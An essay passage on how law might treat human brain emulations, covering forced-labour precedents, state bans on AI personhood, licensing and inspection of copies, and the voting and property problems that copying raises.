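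If a court did accept that copies were persons, the firm could not own them or have the law force them to work off a debt. Alonzo Bailey, a farm worker in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a year's contract and left after about a month. Alabama law treated quitting without repaying the advance as evidence of fraud, and the state sentenced him to hard labour when he could not pay his fine. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck the law down because a state may not force someone to work off a debt by making it a crime to stop. The same rule would apply to the buyer of Tomas's preserved brain, who wanted a copy to drive robots until it had paid for its own revival.

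Civil courts are nearly as unwilling to order people to work. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform only at one London theatre for three months, then accepted a better offer from another. The judge forbade her to sing at the rival theatre but said he could not make her sing at the first. Judges dislike such orders partly because they would have to supervise the work and partly because compelled service looks too much like servitude.

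Wagner could have lived on her savings while she wasn't singing, but a copy that had to pay for its computer could not stop working. If a court forbade it to draft leases for anyone else, it would have to choose between working for the firm and being deleted, so the order would in effect force it to work. Later English judges refused similar orders when a performer's only practical alternative was idleness, and a court that took copies' interests seriously would have to refuse them too.

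### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Some American states have already tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. In 2022, Idaho barred personhood for artificial intelligence, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to recognize legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water and plants, among other things. The lists suggest legislators were thinking mostly about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals.

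None of the three laws mentions emulations. A copy's lawyer would argue that her client's intelligence isn't artificial, because nobody designed it and it developed in a human brain over forty years before being transferred to a computer. The firm would answer that a computer program that reasons is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, and that if it isn't, it must be an inanimate object. The firm seems more likely to win, because judges usually give undefined words their ordinary meaning. It would not need to rely on Utah's catch-all for non-human members of any biological domain, which would be an odd description of software.

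A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. It defines AI to include software that can simulate human-like cognitive functions, which would almost certainly cover a faithful emulation. The bill would prevent an Ohio court from hearing evidence that an emulation has feelings, even if it does.

State laws cannot narrow the federal constitution, so a federal court could still apply the Thirteenth Amendment to a copy in Idaho. But someone outside the firm would first have to know the copy existed and bring a case on its behalf, and the firm could argue that a thing with no legal personality can't have a representative.

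The law can also grant personhood in part. Companies are legal persons that can hold money and sue, though they cannot vote or marry and nobody thinks they feel pain. A legislature could let copies hold wages and sue for mistreatment without deciding whether they are conscious. That would be a sensible first step where people disagree about consciousness. It would not be enough by itself, because a company's owners may dissolve it whenever they like, and a similar status would not protect a copy from being deleted.

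### A licence for every copy

Most proposals for new rules start from the fact that anyone with a file can make another person. Bostrom and Shulman argue that firms and states that create digital minds for profit may lack parental instinct and sympathy, so the law must regulate the reproduction of these minds to prevent lives that would not be good enough. In Ana's case, the firm might have to apply for a licence before starting each copy and show what work the copy would do, who would pay for its computing and how it could leave.

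Licensing would prevent much of the harm before it happened. A regulator could refuse to license 10,000 copies of the most docile applicant, or notice that a firm wanted to start a hundred copies to fill one job. The main drawback is that firms in countries without licences could sell the same work for less. Copies would also need a government office's permission to copy themselves, while almost all humans are free to reproduce. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a right to reproduce would have to change for minds that can copy themselves in minutes.

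Licensing doesn't stop a firm that never applies for a licence, so Bostrom and Shulman also want society to be able to inspect any hardware that could hold such minds. They add that labour laws, including minimum wages and safety rules, may have to cover work done inside computers if most work happens there. They suggest that a trustworthy inspector could be a digital mind whose source code is public, so that both the government and the computer's owner could check what it was looking for. This would work better for an AI written for the job than for an emulated human, because publishing an emulation's code would expose all of that person's secrets.

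How intrusive inspection would be depends on the price of computing. By the rough estimate given earlier, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which governments could easily find by visiting the largest data centres. At that price, few firms would have a reason to run copies. Copies would become cheap lawyers only once computing cost about two thousand times less. The hardware for one would then cost what 5 to 20 H100s cost today, and an ordinary office could hide it. Inspection would therefore become a threat to everyone's privacy at about the time when copies most needed its protection.

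Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it, which would need less surveillance. If the firm gave a copy of Ana a love of leases, an unedited copy would meet the edited one and decide whether the change should stay. This improves on asking for permission beforehand, because the unedited copy would be judging an actual change instead of a promised one. However, each edit would require an extra copy, which would have claims of its own. The decision would also be painful whenever the edited copy was happy and the unedited one was appalled.

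Another difficulty, Bostrom and Shulman observe, is that threats of fines or prison don't deter groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest penalties that set back the goal or punish whoever created the group. For example, a court could take away such a group's contracts instead of deleting members who expected to be deleted anyway. These groups might still survive a ban in any one country, since they can spread across several.

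### Rights, and somewhere to take them

Licences and inspections rely on officials to care about copies. Giving copies rights would let them complain on their own behalf. Sandberg told Live Science that much ordinary law would need rewriting first. He asked whether a contract applies to both parties when someone copies one of them, and whether every copy is guilty of what the original did before the scan.

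It is unclear who should owe a debt after the debtor is copied. If Ana owes $300,000 on her house and each of her 1,000 copies inherits the contract, the bank that lent to one woman now has 1,001 debtors. If no copy inherits it, a man who owes money could pay for a fatal scan, and his emulation would owe nothing. A fair rule would let the bank collect only once, from whoever kept the property the loan paid for.

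Sandberg also pointed out that copies would know privileged information about each other, which would make them obvious witnesses at a trial. In the United States nobody has to testify against herself. Ana could perhaps invoke this right for a copy that counts as her, but if the copy counts as somebody else, a prosecutor could seize her scan, start a copy and make it answer every question she had refused to answer. The safest rule would forbid courts to start a copy to question it, whether or not they consider it the same person.

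Even the first scan could be a crime. Sandberg noted that a scan that destroys the brain would amount to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The American states that permit assisted dying limit it to people who are terminally ill, so a laboratory that scanned a healthy volunteer this way would risk a homicide charge. If the scan succeeded, the law would consider the copy dead.

A right does little for an emulation that has nowhere else to go. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) treats the vulnerability of emulated minds, or "sims", as mostly a problem of institutional design rather than individual ethics. It concludes that competing institutions are more likely to protect sims than a central authority with a monopoly on power.

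There is a good case for having several inspectors and many places for copies to live. If a single agency inspected every computer and the largest firms gained control of it, copies would have nobody else to turn to. A government that held the only register of copies could also become their worst employer. With several inspectors, a copy that one of them ignored could try another. Copies could also move unusually easily, since a new host could have the file within hours, although someone would have to make sure that the old host did not keep a duplicate.

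However, competition helps whoever does the choosing. Hosts will compete to treat copies well if the copies choose where to run, but if the firms that own the computers choose, countries and inspectors will compete to be the least strict, as some countries already do for shipping companies that want to register their ships cheaply. A copy of Ana that does not know the date and cannot send a message cannot choose where to run. Chomanski's approach therefore seems to need at least one rule that applies everywhere, that every copy may leave and take its file with it. Somebody with the power to open a locked data centre would have to enforce that rule, so some inspection would remain.

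Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove people's wish to reverse them. That seems a reason for legislators to prefer temporary licences and stored scans over measures such as a constitutional ban on personhood for copies or permanent property rights in them.

### One person, a thousand votes

If copies had full rights, the most obvious problem would be that someone could win an election by making more voters. At $2 an hour, running a copy for all of election day costs $48. A candidate who was 10,000 votes behind in a city could make up the difference for $480,000, using copies of her most devoted supporter. Sandberg calls this "ballot box stuffing". Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the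 production of such minds.

Large families also add voters who may think like their parents, but only after eighteen years. A similar waiting period for copies would have to be measured in either calendar time or the copy's experienced time. With calendar time, someone could run copies at a thousandth of human speed for $17.52 a year each, so each vote would cost about $315. With experienced time, each vote would cost about $315,000 at any speed, which would discourage nearly everyone. But an honest copy of Ana, who had been voting for twenty years before her scan, would then lose her vote until she was effectively sixty.

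Another solution is to let Ana and her copies share one vote, so that nobody could gain influence by starting more copies. This works well on the day of the scan, when all of them would vote alike anyway. But after ten years, a copy with its own job and friends would have only about a thousandth of a say in the laws it lived under, and Ana would have lost nearly all of her say to women she might never have met, even if a thief had started the copies.

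Limiting the number of copies avoids these problems, which is a strong argument for licences. A country that allowed only as many new copies each year as it could house and support could give each of them a full vote after a few years, much as it does with immigrants. It might have to withhold the vote for longer from copies that someone had started illegally, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest. That would be hard on the copies, who broke no law, but the country could at least give them a non-voting representative who could speak and question ministers.

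### Who owns the house?

Property raises the opposite problem, because copying a person multiplies votes but not houses. Sandberg wondered about giving each copy an equal share. If Ana had $500,000 in savings and a thousand copies, she and each copy would be left with $499.50, which would buy a copy about ten days of computing. Anyone who stole her scan could ruin her by making the copies, without touching her bank account. Sandberg also asked about inactive backups. These should not get a share, because a scan that isn't running needs nothing.

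Leaving everything with Ana is more practical, but then each copy wakes up with no money. The fair solution is to make whoever started the copy provide for it, since that person chose to create it and normally profits from it. If the original died in the scan and there is only one copy, giving it the property seems obviously right because there is no rival claimant, but present law would pass the estate to the heirs. Some people who arrange to have their bodies preserved already set up trusts in the hope of getting their money back after revival. A volunteer for a destructive scan could try the same, though a court would have to accept a copy as the beneficiary.

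A copy's knowledge is also a kind of property. Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to restrict digital minds from selling valuable intellectual property they contain, because otherwise nobody would pay to train them. If teaching Ana a speciality cost $500,000, one trained copy could sell a duplicate of itself to a rival for much less. The restriction protects investment, but it shouldn't become a reason to stop the copy from leaving. Employers who spend heavily on training people still have to let them leave, and usually rely on a promise not to disclose secrets.

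Public support would be harder to protect than private savings. Suppose a government pays every resident $1,500 a month. A copy costs $1,440 a month to run at human speed, so a landlord with spare computers could start a million copies, charge each one its whole income as rent and make $60 million a month. Running them at a tenth of human speed would raise his profit to nearly $1.4 billion a month. Bostrom and Shulman point out that with digital minds, a guaranteed income would need protection from population growth almost at once, rather than after many generations, as economists have long worried. Making whoever starts a copy pay for its support would remove the landlord's profit, but then only the rich could afford to copy themselves.
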